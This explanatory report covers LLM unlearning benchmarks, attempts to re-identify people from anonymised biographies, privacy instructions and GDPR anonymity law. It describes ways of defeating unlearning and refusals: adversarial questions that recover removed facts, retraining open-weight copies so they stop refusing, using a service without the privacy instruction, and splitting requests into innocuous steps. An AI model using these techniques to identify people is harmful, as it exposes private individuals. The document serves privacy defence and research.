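RWKU is a benchmark built on 200 of the most famous people with Wikipedia pages. Jin and colleagues wrote 13,131 questions about them and 11,379 to test whether the model keeps its knowledge of related subjects. After its knowledge of Stephen King is removed, for example, a model shouldn't be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people. The researchers removed the model's knowledge of one person at a time. Each score measures how much of the true answer appeared in the model's answer.

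| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, a gentler form of gradient ascent | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

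After refusal training, the model stopped answering most direct questions but could still complete sentences about the person nearly as well as before, so direct questions are a poor test. The instruction, which changes no parameters, worked best on this model but barely worked on the smaller Phi-3. Every method also damaged related knowledge.

The adversarial questions included nine types of attack. One type gave the model facts about the person and asked for the name, as an intruder with an anonymised biography would. Jin and colleagues list it among the four types that were effective at recovering removed knowledge.

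Removing facts about many people at once was harder still. With gradient ascent, the model started to break down when the researchers removed 30 people together, and a developer who offered removal to the public could receive requests from far more. *RepSelect* (2026) tests a newer method on RWKU, removing ten people together. Its test is also harder, because an attacker retrains the model on half of the passages it was supposed to forget.

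#### Whose facts are hardest to remove

Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. They then used question-and-answer pairs to make the models forget where certain people worked. In the smallest model, correct answers fell below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. But when asked to complete a biography instead, the model retained about 20 percentage points more of the information about the frequent people than about the infrequent ones. Larger models answered fewer of the questions correctly but retained more of the information when completing biographies.

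They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, using real facts such as capital cities. Rare facts were easier to remove than common ones. Some common facts seemed to be gone when the researchers asked the model for them, but it still identified them as true.

Frequency isn't the only influence on whether a fact survives unlearning. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested unlearning on facts about United States senators and found that survival depended on both the method and how closely a fact was connected to others. Well-connected facts were more likely to survive when the model was trained to give generic answers, but more likely to disappear under gradient ascent. We therefore can't assume that every method fails most on the best-documented people, though Krishnan and colleagues' results suggest that gradient ascent often does.

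Facts about private people may also remain in a model after unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personal information supposedly removed from models can still be recovered. In general, a model may still contain a fact that it no longer gives when asked.

#### Describing the person without the name

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) ran the test closest to the archive's problem. They gave models a description of a person without the name and asked which of several other facts was true of the same person. To answer correctly, a model usually has to identify the person.

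One experiment used unlearning methods to try to remove Qwen3-8B's knowledge of Elon Musk, with 300 questions and answers about him. The test used descriptions that the original model had solved by naming him. Depending on the method, the altered model still chose the right fact for 58–69% of the descriptions and wrote Musk's name in its reasoning for 90–94%.

Llama 3 8B named him much less often, for 0–36% of the descriptions, but it also lost about half or more of its knowledge of related people. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore general damage to the model.

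The reversal curse may explain part of Qwen's result. If models store the link from name to fact separately from the link from fact to name, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect, then unlearning on questions that contain the name may leave the link from fact to name intact. A forget set meant to protect an anonymised biography should also include questions that give the facts and ask for the name.

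Maharjan and Liu repeated the test with other people. Models that had supposedly forgotten popular people still named them in more than 74% of cases. They never named the little-known people, but still chose the right fact 60–90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu consider this the more serious privacy risk, because a filter that looks for names can't detect it. For an archive, though, a model that can't produce the name is much less dangerous. The remaining risk is that it adds a true detail that helps someone search. Some correct choices may also come from general clues, such as two facts about the same kind of career, although the researchers matched the incorrect options by sex, period and field to reduce this.

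### Refusals and privacy instructions

Developers can leave the knowledge in the model and train it to refuse to identify people, or a company that builds a product on the model can add a standing instruction not to. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on the same 143 interviews they had used to compare edits. They instructed the models not to identify, infer or reconstruct anyone's identity, then asked them to do so.

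On average, the share of interviewees named correctly fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than from any of the paper's edits to the text. But results differed very widely between the 12 set-ups.

| Set-up | Named correctly without the instruction | Named correctly with it | Interviews where it still named someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 143 |
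| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0.0% | 4 of 143 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 10 of 143 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 72 of 143 |
| GPT-5 Mini, lowest reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% | 132 of 143 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 139 of 143 |

Across all set-ups, the models still named someone in 727 of 1,716 cases. They were correct in 21.6% of all cases, or about 370, so roughly half of the 727 answers named only the wrong people.

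Withholding the name often gave little protection. In 58% of the 989 answers that named nobody, the model still described the person with details such as occupation, employer and research area. One answer gave the person's field, post and two named institutions, which an intruder could enter into a search engine. In 37% of the 989 answers, the model had already found the person's name in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never gave a correct name, but the name appeared in its results for 62% of the interviews. Anyone who can read its search record could find the name there.

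An intruder can also avoid the instruction by using the model through a service that doesn't add it. Trained refusals are harder to remove, but they depend on the model detecting what the user is trying to do. In their study of Anthropic's real interviews, Wen and Li used one method that split the work into steps that never mentioned identifying anyone. This method found 27 of the 43 people they matched.

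Privacy instructions are still useful when the archive controls the model. If the archive offers visitors a chatbot for exploring its collection, it can add a privacy instruction, turn off web search and check each answer for names and revealing descriptions before showing it. These measures protect the text only if visitors can't copy it into another chatbot.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters. If the developer releases a corrected version, people can keep using the old one, and can retrain a copy to stop it refusing. The models that did best from memory in Wen and Li's tests are all open-weight.

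The protection depends on the least protected model an intruder can get. If nine developers remove every link between Ines Harcastle and her prize, and a tenth does nothing, the intruder can use the tenth developer's model. The archive can ask developers to remove facts about her, but it shouldn't treat agreement from some of them as a reason to release a more detailed biography. It should test the text on models without privacy instructions, including older open-weight models that people can still download.

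## Deciding whether the text or the model is anonymous in law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information about a living person who is or could be identified. An archive has to decide whether its edited biography is still personal data, and a company that offers a language model has to decide whether the model contains any. The two answers can differ. The poet's 25-word biography may be anonymous even if every model has memorised her birthplace. Her neighbours can recognise her from the full version, whether or not a model has memorised anything about her.

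### The test for a text

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Cost, time and available technology all count. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained the test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Under the guidelines, the chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The archive can disregard a method that is impossible, that takes disproportionate time, money or labour, or that the law effectively prevents people from using.

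Suppose a chatbot names Ines Harcastle from the biography in nine attempts out of ten, and doesn't confidently name anyone for the invented biographies. The method is free and takes a minute, so the text is almost certainly personal data. The case is harder if her name comes up once in 50 attempts, among dozens of others. The EDPB asks whether a technique gives a result reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently. It gives the example of an attacker who correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which employee earns it, and says this technique fails the test. But an intruder who can check each suggested poet can tell which one the biography describes.

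The EDPB sets no percentage, so the 5% limit the archive chose for its own tests is not a legal threshold. A description identifies someone, even without a name, if it distinguishes them from others in a given context, as "the vet on the town council" would in Port Ellerby.

An archive also can't safely argue that nobody would have a motive to identify someone. The EDPB cautions against relying on this because motives are hard to prove, can change, and don't matter when someone identifies a person by accident. It doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, so a chatbot's terms of use would be weak protection even if they forbade identifying people.

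An anonymous text can become personal data again after release if identification becomes likely enough. The archive is accountable for what it does with the text from then on. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of finding and combining scattered information, so it recommends periodic reassessment.

### Whose means count

The closest court case to an anonymised biography concerns a 2020 press release in which OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, announced that it had uncovered fraud by a Greek scientist. The release didn't name her, but it mentioned that her father worked at the university involved, and a German journalist identified her. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that the release was not personal data, because an investigative journalist is not an "average reader" (European Law Blog, 2024).

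The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024 and sent the case back to the General Court. In October 2025 the General Court ordered the European Commission to pay the scientist €50,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*. An archive that publishes a biography therefore has to consider the most capable of its likely readers as well as typical ones.

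*EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025, concerns data sent to one known recipient. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that this broke the rules.

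The Court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that otherwise the test of reasonable means would have no practical effect. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if it had no way to undo the coding, but they remained personal data for the SRB, which could still match codes to names. The SRB also had to tell people about recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could later undo the coding. The legal journal eucrim notes that the Court also treated the opinions themselves as personal data of the people who expressed them, which matters for letters and interviews.

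The table applies these rulings to the poet's biography, with her name removed.

| Who has the text | Whose means count | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The archive, which keeps the original | The archive's | Personal data |
| One researcher in a supervised reading room | The researcher's, and those of anyone likely to receive the text from the researcher | Possibly anonymous, if the researcher can't take a copy or search for the details |
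| Readers of a public website | Anyone's, including journalists and neighbours | Personal data until the archive removes the prize and much else |

The EDPB adds that if a recipient is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the person, the data counts as personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the recipient who passes it on. It also applies the test to collections, so an archive that releases 1,000 biographies as one file must treat the whole file as personal data if even one subject remains identifiable, unless it handles the parts separately.

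### Three criteria, and a proposal to change the definition

The EDPB's draft update to guidance from 2014 offers three criteria. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis.

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. A biography nearly always fails, because no two lives are alike.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere. The 2004 prize fails this criterion. The EDPB thinks data is likely to pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere, as with answers to some opinion surveys.
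- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to work out something new about a particular person that could affect that person's rights or interests. Conclusions that follow from general knowledge don't count.

The criteria suit tables better than biographies. For most biographies, the decision will depend on the further analysis of whether the unique record, and anything a reader could link to it, singles out a real person. The closed-book and search tests measure something close to this. The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

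In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that it excludes information held by an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The exclusion would apply only to that organisation. The EDPB and the EDPS criticised the new definition in February 2026 (Kaufmann, *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The same month, a compromise draft for the national governments in the Council of the EU dropped it, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The draft of 21 May also left it out (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

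In July, the member drafting the European Parliament's negotiating position also opposed changing the definition, and criticised governments for failing to agree on the wider package (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The change therefore looks unlikely, and an archive should plan around the existing definition.

### Two fines for data that was not anonymous

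Two decisions against the health data company IQVIA show how regulators treat a claim of anonymity. On 23 September 2026 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, each patient had a permanent code that linked their year of birth, sex, location, diagnoses and prescriptions. The Garante found that this made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information about roughly 3,370 patients.

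The French regulator, the CNIL, had fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in May. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that the company relied on the SRB judgment to argue that its data was anonymous. The CNIL rejected this argument because of the patient codes, the depth of the data and the fact that it could be combined with public information. It also pointed out that, before the judgment, IQVIA had never disputed that the data was personal.

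Both fines were for breaking the ordinary rules, which applied once the companies' claims of anonymity had failed, and not for the failed anonymisation itself. In Italy the failings included the lack of a proper legal basis, and in France they included breaches of the conditions under which the CNIL had authorised the databases.

Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that IQVIA had commissioned a risk assessment based on k-anonymity, which requires several people to share each combination of chosen details. The Garante reportedly objected that such a measure covers only some of the details and can leave a risk of singling someone out. An archive would make the same mistake if, when counting the people who fit a text, it counted vets born in the 1950s but ignored the ferry.

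### Does the model contain personal data?

In its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not contain personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the mathematical relationships between them, so the model contains no entry about Ines Harcastle. It also argued that a token doesn't identify a particular person, unlike the codes in earlier EU cases, such as internet addresses. The authority added that extracting training data can take disproportionate effort, and that a correct output doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact.

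On this view, people can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. Developers must still train the model lawfully, but unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful.

The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator. It reasoned that a model's parameters can contain personal data even though they don't look like records. A developer can call a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators must judge each model on the evidence. If a developer can't document the measures it took to make a model anonymous, a regulator may find that the developer has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance.

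Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak because every digital file consists of numbers, and the information somebody can extract from them is what matters. If a model outputs "Port Ellerby" for the poet and for none of the control names, it contains information about her, even if training has spread that information widely across the parameters.

The argument about effort is stronger, but whether it holds depends on the person. An attack that needs thousands of prompts and half the original document may well be disproportionate, but asking where a film star was born is not. Wang and Song found that current models recognise more than nine in ten of the most-viewed people on Wikipedia. Hamburg may be correct that there is little to extract about people like the EU residents whose occupations GPT-4o almost never got right.

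The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the anonymisation works for everyone in it. If the same rule applies to models, a general-purpose model that states facts about living politicians isn't anonymous, even if it has memorised nothing about most people.

Hamburg is right that a correct answer may be a guess, and the EDPB's new draft suggests a way to check. Let *D* be the original data, *D*′ the same data without anything about the person, and *A* the process applied to the data, which for a model is training. If an inference works equally well from *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D*′), it comes from general knowledge and not from that person's data.

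| Answer about the poet | Probability from *A*(*D*) | Probability from *A*(*D*′) | Depends on her data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language: English | 97% | 96% | Hardly |
| Birthplace: Port Ellerby | 40% | 0.1% | Yes |

These probabilities are invented. Nobody can retrain a commercial model for each person who asks, but control names are a cheap approximation.

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models contained copies of copyrighted works. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that an image model's parameters were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the pictures. A week later, in a case brought by GEMA, a German society for songwriters and publishers, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. Simple prompts reproduced the lyrics, and the court held that it made no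 difference that the parameters were only numbers.

The Munich and London rulings were both first-instance decisions on copyright, which protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, whereas data protection law covers facts in any form. The Munich court's reasoning therefore supports the EDPB's view of parameters but does not settle the question, and the London ruling gives little help in deciding whether a language model contains someone's place of birth.

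Even if a model is anonymous, its developer usually handles personal data while collecting the training text. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, the EDPB notes that companies often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. They must then show that the scraping is necessary and that people's rights don't outweigh those interests. The board recommends filtering out certain categories of data, choosing reliable sources, and recording the date of collection so that old facts aren't mistaken for current ones.

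### Public figures and the dead

A prime minister's place of birth is personal data under the GDPR, even though encyclopedias publish it. But a person's fame can affect what others may do with such data. Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic, artistic and literary work. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted that a person's role in public life can justify keeping a search result that a private person could require the search engine to remove.

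An archive whose biography fails the anonymity test may therefore still be able to publish it. It has to comply with the GDPR, identify a legal basis and check its country's exemptions for expression and archives. The case for publishing is strongest for facts connected with a public role, such as the poet's prize and her council votes, and weakest for her health or her family. But the archive shouldn't call the text anonymous, because the EDPB tells organisations not to use that word, or "de-identified", when people remain identifiable. If the archive promised the poet anonymity, it is still bound by that promise even if it has a legal basis for naming her.

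The GDPR doesn't protect the personal data of dead people, though individual countries may have their own rules. If the poet had died, the GDPR wouldn't cover most of her biography, but it would still cover a passage about her living daughter's illness.

### Requests to correct or erase

A living person can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data under Article 16, or to erase data under Article 17. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Article 17 makes exceptions where the data is necessary for freedom of expression or for some archiving in the public interest. The poet would need to make separate requests to the archive about its text and to a developer about its model, and success with one doesn't affect the other.

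The dispute about parameters also affects how developers can respond to requests. Under Hamburg's view, a developer could satisfy the poet by stopping the chatbot from giving the disputed answer. Under the EDPB's view, the model itself may contain her data, and Opinion 28/2024 lists deletion of the model among the measures available to regulators when a developer has trained it unlawfully. Facts can still be recovered after unlearning, and blocking an answer does not remove them from the model, so a developer may be unable to show that it has erased anything.

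The best-known complaints concern false answers. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. This would be a poor outcome for a public figure, because readers would lose the accurate information as well.

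In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway about an answer that described a man with no criminal record as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also gave the correct number and sex of his children and his home town. True details make an invented crime more damaging than pure invention, because they make the person recognisable. The answers in both complaints named a person, so they were personal data even on Hamburg's view, and the GDPR's accuracy requirement applied to them whether or not parameters store personal data.

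### How American rules differ

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its usual term is de-identification. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as more legal than technical, because the law regulates data only while the data identifies someone.

Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a hospital or insurer can de-identify records in two ways. The "safe harbor" method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, towns and all parts of dates except the year, and the organisation must not actually know that what remains could identify someone. For the poet, this would remove "Port Ellerby" but could leave 1958, her profession and the 2004 prize, unless the prize counted as a unique characteristic. The second method, which is much closer to the European test, requires an expert to determine that the risk of identification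 is very small and to document the analysis. HIPAA wouldn't normally cover an archive, so the comparison mainly shows why a checklist designed for medical records works badly for biographies.

California goes further than Hamburg on models. Since January 2025, its consumer privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the act excludes much publicly available information, so it offers public figures little protection against a model that has memorised their Wikipedia pages.

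### The record to keep

If someone later identifies the poet, the archive will have to show what it knew and did at the time. The EDPB expects organisations to document the anonymisation and the testing and to keep the documents, but it doesn't prescribe a format. The following entries would cover the poet's biography.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and audience | Public website; readers may include journalists and people from Port Ellerby |
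| Text | Original, every tested version, and the exact version released |
| Edits | "Removed the 2004 prize: one winner, list online" |
| People who fit | About 125, with the assumed shares and their sources |
| Other sources checked | Prize list, council minutes, local newspaper, obituaries |
| Models and settings | Names, versions, dates, reasoning level, search on or off |
| Prompts and rules | Full wording, number of attempts, and the match rule fixed in advance |
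| Results | Every name given, right or wrong, with confidence, refusals and search queries |
| Comparisons | Guessing baseline and invented biographies |
| Decision | Who approved the release, on what limit, and any doubts they recorded |
| Review | A date, and events that bring it forward, such as a new biography of her or a much stronger model |

The raw answers matter more than a summary such as "tested with three chatbots, no match", because a regulator can't tell from that summary whether the models refused, had search switched off or received an earlier draft.

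The record is personal data, since it contains the poet's name, the original text and the searches that led to her. The archive should store it apart from the released text, restrict access to the people who need it, and set a date for deciding whether to keep it. A public note can state when the archive ran its test and what kinds of detail it removed, without repeating the details.
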